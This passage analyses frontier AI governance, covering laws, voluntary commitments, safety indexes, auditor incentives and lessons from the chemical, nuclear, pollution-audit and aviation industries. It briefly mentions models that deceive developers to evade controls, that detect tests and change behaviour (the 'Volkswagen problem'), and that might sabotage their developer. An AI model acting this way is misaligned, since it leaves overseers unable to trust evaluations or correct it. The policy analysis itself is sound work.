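They express the last condition as a comparison of costs. Let C be the cost of planning and M the gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which the firm learns only after planning. Without any law, a firm will plan if the expected value of M is greater than C, and it will carry out the plan if M is positive. Suppose a set of tests costs $10 million and the firm expects to gain $4 million from what it learns. It will run the tests only if the expected penalty for skipping them is more than $6 million. If the tests reveal a danger, and fixing it means a delay that costs $200 million,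 the expected penalty for ignoring the plan would have to exceed $200 million. If the firm has a one in two chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be over $400 million.

Some laws rely on the hope that companies will have their own reasons to act. Massachusetts requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but does not require them to follow the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects anyway, since using fewer chemicals often saves money. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think the results of such strategies are generally too unreliable to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. An AI developer might similarly protect its model weights without much pressure, because theft would hurt it, but it may need more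 pressure to delay a profitable model.

If a regulator can force a company to carry out whatever it plans, the company has a reason to plan less or to hide what it finds. An AI developer's easiest response is to promise less. When California began to enforce companies' frameworks, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the state and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is a reasonable way to keep experimenting with stricter rules than the law requires, but it may leave the state unable to enforce them.

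### Rules in force and in draft

On 5 December 2026, the main rules and proposals stood as follows:

| Rule | Status | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 | Management-based, with some features of enforced self-regulation |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Management-based |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, with duties starting later | Rules for auditors, while audits stay optional |
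| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Management-based |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026, testing framework unpublished | Voluntary on paper |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, revision announced in November | Management-based, with outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Licensing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government standards, with power to block a model |

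The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties it covers in the EU's AI Act are binding, and a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets them another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

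The safety chapter covers the most capable models. A developer writes a framework and assesses four named risks: chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before selling it in the EU. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but has to justify the decision.

Unusually, the chapter also divides up risk duties inside the firm. A board committee or independent body oversees the process. Executives and the operational managers below them own the risks. Someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors their work, and an audit function assures the board that the arrangement is adequate. This resembles the three lines model with the board on top. A developer that follows the suggested allocation is presumed to have met the requirement, but the executive who monitors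 risk must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice president fits that condition badly, although the company could give the monitoring role to someone else.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can therefore punish a company for violating its framework, but not merely for replacing it with a weaker one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. In the EU, the larger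 company could be fined up to $1.5 billion, or 3% of its revenue.

The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and made the law similar to SB 53, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Coglianese and Lazer would expect lawmakers to replace a rule about outcomes with one about plans when nobody can measure the outcome, but industry lobbying explains the change just as well.

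According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states' definitions of an incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which counts even without such harm. An attack that injures nobody, like the one on Hugging Face, may therefore be hard to classify.

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may check an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest would impair their judgement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An optional higher tier gives some organisations a government credential. Governor Gavin Newsom later ordered officials to bring some of the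 deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of stationing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. But developers still don't have to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

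Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The framework seems less voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release as a formal version of what the administration already does. If so, developers have to satisfy officials whose tests are not public, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal was justified or whether an approval meant much. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire the outside auditors they promised in September's voluntary accord.

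The three main bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ in how much they leave to the company. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on companies' own risk plans, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding new duties in those areas. According to a summary that co-sponsor Lori Trahan published in November, the bill would instead let stricter state laws stand.

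Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

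OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would make developers wait for tests by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that such a requirement would bind only as far as the tester had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Because there are roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the institute suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

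None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### A limit that rivals set together

Companies need not wait for Congress if they can agree on binding rules among themselves. In September, OpenAI offered to work with other laboratories on "industry-led standards", even if these slowed progress, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, according to The Next Web. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

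They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement could forbid any model from scoring below a set perplexity on an agreed text until its developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

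This would be a performance-based rule. Such rules are attractive because a number is easier to check than a plan, but they work only to the extent that the number tracks what people care about. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

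Even with a better measure, someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Rival developers are well qualified to do this, but each has an interest in holding the others back and in getting lenient treatment for itself. An agreement among competitors to restrain their products might breach competition law unless a government approved it. It also would not bind a developer that did not join.

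### Knowledge, speed and who can change the rule

The best argument for self-governance is that developers know more than anyone else about their models and can act on that knowledge immediately. OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra on the night that early tests caused concern. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for a year and a half, by which time the tests its drafters had in mind could be obsolete. A bad rule is also hard to remove once companies have built their procedures around it. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He still wants a federal law, but one that creates a market of verifiers and lets the technical standards change.

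Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that less careful rivals would carry on. That reasoning supports a law at least as well as it supports dropping the promise, since a law would stop the rivals too. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now makes this case himself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Critics in the article object that this would still allow the most dangerous advances.

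Companies can also rewrite their voluntary commitments when these become burdensome, and no outside body has a right to an explanation. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants a system in which safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration's licensing of medical devices that contain AI shows what an outside body can do. The agency examines evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm, and can withdraw its permission. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a version of Bovens's test to this regulation and rates its accountability as strong. This is one researcher's rating, and most of the more than 1,250 authorised devices are narrow systems that reviewers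 can still assess. The agency had not authorised any generative AI device by early 2025, so it has the least experience with the kind of system that a licensing body for frontier models would have to assess.

The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest. A developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to let it write the technical parts of a safety plan. But deciding whether to have a plan, who may read it, or when to give it up takes little technical knowledge, so the developer's expertise is a poor reason to leave those decisions to it.

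### How companies shape what compliance means

Requiring a plan leaves open what counts as a good one. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that regulated organisations often answer such questions before any judge does. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it or specify what an employer had to do. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another as the way to comply. Judges came to accept these measures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking whether they worked.

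In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases that depends partly on having a complaint procedure. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases and found that judges deferred to complaint procedures and similar structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when a case depended on something they could not observe directly. This is worrying for AI, because a judge cannot observe whether a model is safe.

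AI safety frameworks began as company documents in 2023, and the EU and California later made them compulsory. Under California's SB 53, developers must explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which they largely create themselves. Under one of the state's new auditing laws, a company that has been audited may be less liable for harm.

Developers also draft laws. Anthropic has given members of Congress a bill that borrows wording from California's statutes, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would require regular outside reviews, and evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The catastrophe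 would have to be on the same scale as in SB 53. The bill would also override some state laws.

Even if Edelman is right, the borrowed practices may still be good ones. Legislators had nowhere else to get them, and OpenAI's framework led the company to classify Astra in the most restrictive category for cybersecurity. The risk is that regulators will later start to treat a well-written framework as proof of safety. It would be a good sign if the AI Office or a court eventually rejected a framework because its tests were too weak to find the danger.

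### Regulating companies instead of single models

Most of these laws apply to a company because of a model it develops, usually one above a certain size. Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that regulators should first ask whether the company is likely to cause a catastrophe, and treat the safety of its latest product as one part of the answer.

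Some dangers are not specific to any one model. A thief who steals model weights can remove their safeguards, and the risk of theft depends on how quickly the company patches its software and whether staff read work email on their own phones. A regulator that reviews models only when they launch will also miss those that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

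Brundage also raises what he calls the Volkswagen problem. The carmaker designed its vehicles to behave differently during emissions tests, so testing more cars in the same way would not have exposed the fraud. An investigator had to find out what the engineers had done and what pressure they were under. A model that detects a test and changes its behaviour creates the same difficulty, even if everyone at the company is honest.

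Brundage's claim that companies change more slowly than their products has held up less well, given how often Anthropic has since revised its scaling policy and OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams. A company is still easier to identify than a "system", which can change with a new filter or more computing power per answer. He accepts that assessors must still sometimes examine individual systems to tell whether a company is following its policies.

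Laws that target companies must also define which companies they cover. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, which would leave out a rich laboratory that trained a powerful model but sold nothing. Anthropic's proposed threshold would also cover any developer of very large models that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

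Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would go furthest. It would require every AI company to hold a public charter, modelled on those of national banks and renewable every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) lists the conditions, which include an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and quarterly safety certifications that executives sign under penalty of perjury. The personal risk to executives might be a stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine on their employer. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank or hospital that trains its own models would need a charter.

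## How self-regulation and company-paid auditing have performed

Most laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to compare developers who follow them with developers who only made promises. Researchers have instead scored what companies publish about keeping their promises, which doesn't measure how safe the companies are. Older industries offer better evidence about results, because people could sometimes measure what happened after companies wrote their own rules or hired their own inspectors.

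### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

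The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, averaging 92%. That average is inflated by companies that passed automatically because they make no models that generate sound or images. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section 23%, because Palantir gets no marks in one place and full marks in the other.

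A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence in what the company had published. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company with excellent security that keeps quiet about it scores the same as a company with none. Companies also have good reason to say little about security. On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the average score was 34% and half the companies scored zero. Secrecy explains those scores much less well, because a reward scheme works only if people know it exists.

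It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its model's capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so companies could judge their own compliance. Salesforce, for instance, said it rewarded people who find flaws, but did not specify that its scheme covered AI systems.

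### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no indicators. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from testing for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside research and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about on the US school scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

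| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's decline means very little. The company missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and one passage of the report still gives it a C+. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the winter edition. Those changes may explain OpenAI's small drop, but they are less likely to explain why xAI and DeepSeek each fell from a D to an F.

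Experts can notice things that a checklist would miss. The reviewers noted in their comments that OpenAI finished some external testing only after its staff were already using the model widely, which left the risks of internal use largely unexamined. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's internal tests a few weeks after the evidence cut-off, so the reviewers had identified an important weakness in advance. OpenAI still shared the best grade for risk assessment, a C+, and a customer who looked only at the grades would not have learned of the problem.

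The grades also depend on the priorities of the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation that commissioned them and chose both the questions and the experts. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company that sincerely thinks a prohibition would be a mistake can lose marks for disagreeing. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or one severe reviewer pulled an average down. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released every score with a justification.

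For these reasons, the index is weak evidence that a company deserves a C rather than a B. Its ranking of companies is more reliable, and Wang and colleagues also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the top three. But both groups worked mainly from public information, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored safety frameworks, so the agreement may partly reflect how much these three companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

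Grading companies on their incidents may also discourage them from disclosing them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them to stop reporting them. The index reduces this problem by considering how a company responded to an incident, but a company that never disclosed the incident would still look better than one that did.

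### What older industries have in common with AI

Four older schemes resemble the arrangements at AI developers. American chemical companies wrote a joint safety code, nuclear operators inspected one another, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid private auditors, and Boeing employees certified aircraft on the government's behalf.

| | Can outsiders measure the outcome? | How many firms? | Does one firm's accident threaten the others? | Is there a regulator behind the scheme? |
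|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical code | Yes, from each plant's reported emissions | About 180 members | Yes, through the industry's reputation | For pollution law, but not for the code |
| Nuclear inspection | Partly, because serious accidents are rare | A few dozen operators | Yes, very strongly | Yes, and it can close a reactor |
| Gujarat audits | Yes, by sampling air and water | 473 plants in the trial | Not much | Yes, and it can have a plant's electricity cut off |
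| Boeing certification | Crashes are obvious, but come too late | One, with one main rival | Not much | Yes, and it can ground an aircraft |
| Frontier AI | Only in part | About five | Probably, through new laws | In the EU, and to a limited extent in the US |

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the decade, during which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but let them decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year and did not need outside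 verification. The association had not expelled any member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American law required these plants to report their toxic emissions, and the study weighted more poisonous chemicals more heavily. It then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far above or below that level each plant was.

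Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. After adjusting for size and other differences, the researchers found that non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts was about 11 percentage points higher than before 1990, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher.

This is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox used a method that controls for permanent differences between companies, the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. This was a weak test, because it could estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. The researchers did not measure accidents or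 worker safety, which the codes also covered.

They favour opportunism as the explanation. A poor performer can join to benefit from the programme's reputation, and a member can reduce its efforts once joining has eased the pressure on it. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the consequences of failing to regulate itself, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

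Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported large reductions. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had probably not caused them. AI developers publish similar before-and-after figures when they report that a new model refuses more harmful requests than the last one. Those figures don't show that the company's safety framework caused the improvement.

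Some of Responsible Care's weaknesses could easily recur in AI. It consisted mostly of rules about management, as safety frameworks do, and competition law limited how far members could punish one another. There are only about five frontier developers, so it should be easier to notice which ones are not making an effort. But nobody could repeat this study on AI developers, because there is no measure like a plant's emissions that they must all report.

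The chemical industry eventually tightened its Responsible Care programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits this research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Because emissions data were public, two academics could do some of the checking that the association had left out.

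### Inspection by other nuclear operators

American nuclear operators appear to have regulated themselves more successfully. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, rate each plant. The institute keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

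The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. King and Lenox summarise Rees's view that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and they identify several advantages it had over Responsible Care: there were fewer companies, regulation limited economic competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the scheme as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

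Rees's evidence is a case study, which makes it weaker than the chemical data. All the operators joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which makes it hard to separate the effects of those rules from the effects of self-regulation.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few in number and have some interests in common. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter laws for all of them, so each has a reason to care about the others' standards. But AI developers compete much more directly. An engineer from one electricity company could inspect another's reactor without either company losing customers. A researcher from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would see methods worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. Nuclear inspectors also knew from long experience what a well-run reactor looks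 like, and nobody has comparable experience of containing a model that can break into other companies' computers.

The nuclear scheme also depended on the institute's willingness to go to the regulator. If AI developers formed a similar body, it would need permission to pass a bad assessment to someone with the power to act on it. No US agency yet has clear legal authority to shut down a dangerous model.

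### Auditors who want to be hired again

AI developers generally choose their own outside evaluators, some of which are businesses that want more work. The example below uses invented figures to show how this could affect what an auditor reports.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each annual audit of a developer, and this year she finds a serious fault. She has a 90% chance of being hired again next year if she leaves it out of her report, and a 40% chance if she includes it. Reporting the fault therefore costs her (0.9 − 0.4) × $200,000 = $100,000 in expected profit. Leaving it out carries a 5% risk that someone discovers the omission and she loses other clients worth $1 million. That is an expected loss of $50,000, so she is financially better off leaving the fault out.

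Two changes could lead her to report the fault. If a public body assigned auditors, her chance of working next year would not depend on what she wrote, so she would gain nothing from silence, and even the 5% risk of discovery would be a reason to report. Regular checks on auditors could also raise the risk of discovery to 20%, and silence would then cost her $200,000 and gain her $100,000. But checks have less effect if the client is worth more. If the same difference in her chances applied to a five-year contract, silence would gain her $500,000, and she would be better off reporting only if the risk of discovery exceeded 50%.

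A client that chooses its own auditor can replace an honest one with someone more accommodating, although many auditors would report a fault regardless of the consequences for themselves.

### The trial in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both changes at once. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors already needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common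 type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years, starting in 2009.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
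| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half |

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

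The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the trial. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Almost all of that fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An accurate audit of an AI developer would also change little if nobody penalised the company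 for what the auditor found.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not establish how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, higher pay without checks would just give a dishonest auditor more money, and checks would be weaker if plants could still choose their auditors.

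AI auditing has almost the same basic conflict of interest. METR avoids part of it by refusing payment, but it still needs developers to invite it back. California's new law on AI auditors relies on registration and rules about financial interests. Gujarat's experience suggests that such safeguards may not be enough, because auditors there invented figures despite certificates and a limit on repeat audits.

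The Gujarat remedy is harder to copy in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later, or repeat a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it can't measure the risk that a model will sabotage its developer. That risk is a matter of judgement, and a disagreement between two evaluators would not show which was wrong. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas very few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them already work closely with particular developers. A central fund would be easier to set up, because it needs only a levy on a handful of rich companies and somebody independent to spend the money.

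Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the findings. India's 2025 national rules adopt only part of the remedy. They assign auditors at random and bar them from financial links with the companies they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later government guidelines.

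### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's own employees, rather than a hired auditor, did much of its certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve every new aircraft design, but it has long delegated part of the work to manufacturers, who have more engineers and know the designs better. Under the arrangement in place at Boeing from 2009, the company selected, paid and managed the employees who acted for the FAA.

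The 737 MAX had new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives published an investigation report written by its Democratic majority. The report described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and it called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of employees doing certification work. Of those who replied, 39% reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

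Delegation is only part of the explanation. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and it also made serious mistakes of its own. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". The FAA lacked important information before the first crash, but afterwards it had a good estimate of the danger. Its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

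A regulator of frontier AI would have the same reasons to delegate as the FAA, and its delegates would face similar pressure, because they would be testing a product their employer wanted to sell quickly. However, the FAA could check a new aircraft against detailed standards that engineers had refined over decades, and no such standards exist for AI models. The two crashes also exposed Boeing's mistake within five months, whereas investigators might never connect an attack to the AI model that helped someone plan it.

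In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and barred managers from interfering with their work. No similar law would back the protection Caputo proposes for safety committees at AI developers.

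## Why standard classifications of organisations fit AI developers badly

The evidence from chemical plants, reactors and aircraft applies to AI developers only as far as they resemble the companies it came from. Organisation theorists have tried for decades to sort organisations into types, so that they can predict how each type will work best and where it is likely to fail. AI developers fit none of the five best-known schemes well. The poor fit matters for safety because each scheme rests on assumptions about how people control their work, and safety staff often need those assumptions to be true.

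| Scheme | What decides the type | Types | Nearest place for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Woodward (1958, 1965) | How the firm produces things | Unit and small batch; large batch and mass; process | Unit production for training, process production for serving customers |
| James Thompson (1967) | How the steps of the work depend on one another | Long-linked; mediating; intensive | All three |
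| Charles Perrow (1967) | How often exceptions arise, and whether staff can analyse them | Routine; engineering; craft; nonroutine | Nonroutine, at least for model behaviour |
| Peter Blau and W. Richard Scott (1962) | Who benefits most | Mutual-benefit; business; service; commonweal | Business, with a commonweal purpose |
| Henry Mintzberg (1979, 1983) | How people coordinate their work | Simple structure; machine bureaucracy; professional bureaucracy; divisionalised form; adhocracy | Adhocracy |

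### One-off training runs and continuous service

In the 1950s, Woodward surveyed 100 manufacturing firms in south-east England to find out whether the management principles of the time led to business success. According to van Niekerk's *Organization Theory* (1979), she first found that the firms had very different structures, and that neither size, industry nor success explained the differences. The differences made sense only when she grouped the firms by how they produced things.

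*Technology* (Dawson, 1992) reproduces Woodward's scale of eleven categories, which runs from single items for individual customers, such as made-to-measure suits, through assembly lines to the continuous production of liquids and gases. Woodward considered continuous production the most technically complex, meaning that its process was the easiest to control and its results the easiest to predict. Firms further along the scale had more levels of management, and firms did better financially when their structure was close to the median for their group. *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations* (Perrow, 2010) gives an admittedly crude summary of her finding, that routine production allowed central control while nonroutine production required decentralisation.

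A training run resembles unit production, at the start of Woodward's scale, because a developer spends months building one model that differs from the last. Serving the model (running it to answer customers' requests) resembles process production, at the far end, because the same process runs day and night. Woodward's later work suggests that one company could manage both. Among her unit and small-batch firms, 75% had a single control system that somebody ran in person, and 95% of process firms had a single system built into their procedures and machines. Control was most fragmented in large-batch and mass production, which AI developers largely skip.

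Serving a model resembles process production in its steady flow, but its results are uncertain, like those of a prototype workshop. A refinery is easy to control partly because it produces the same liquid every hour. An AI developer can predict how many requests its computers will handle, but not everything the model will write in reply.

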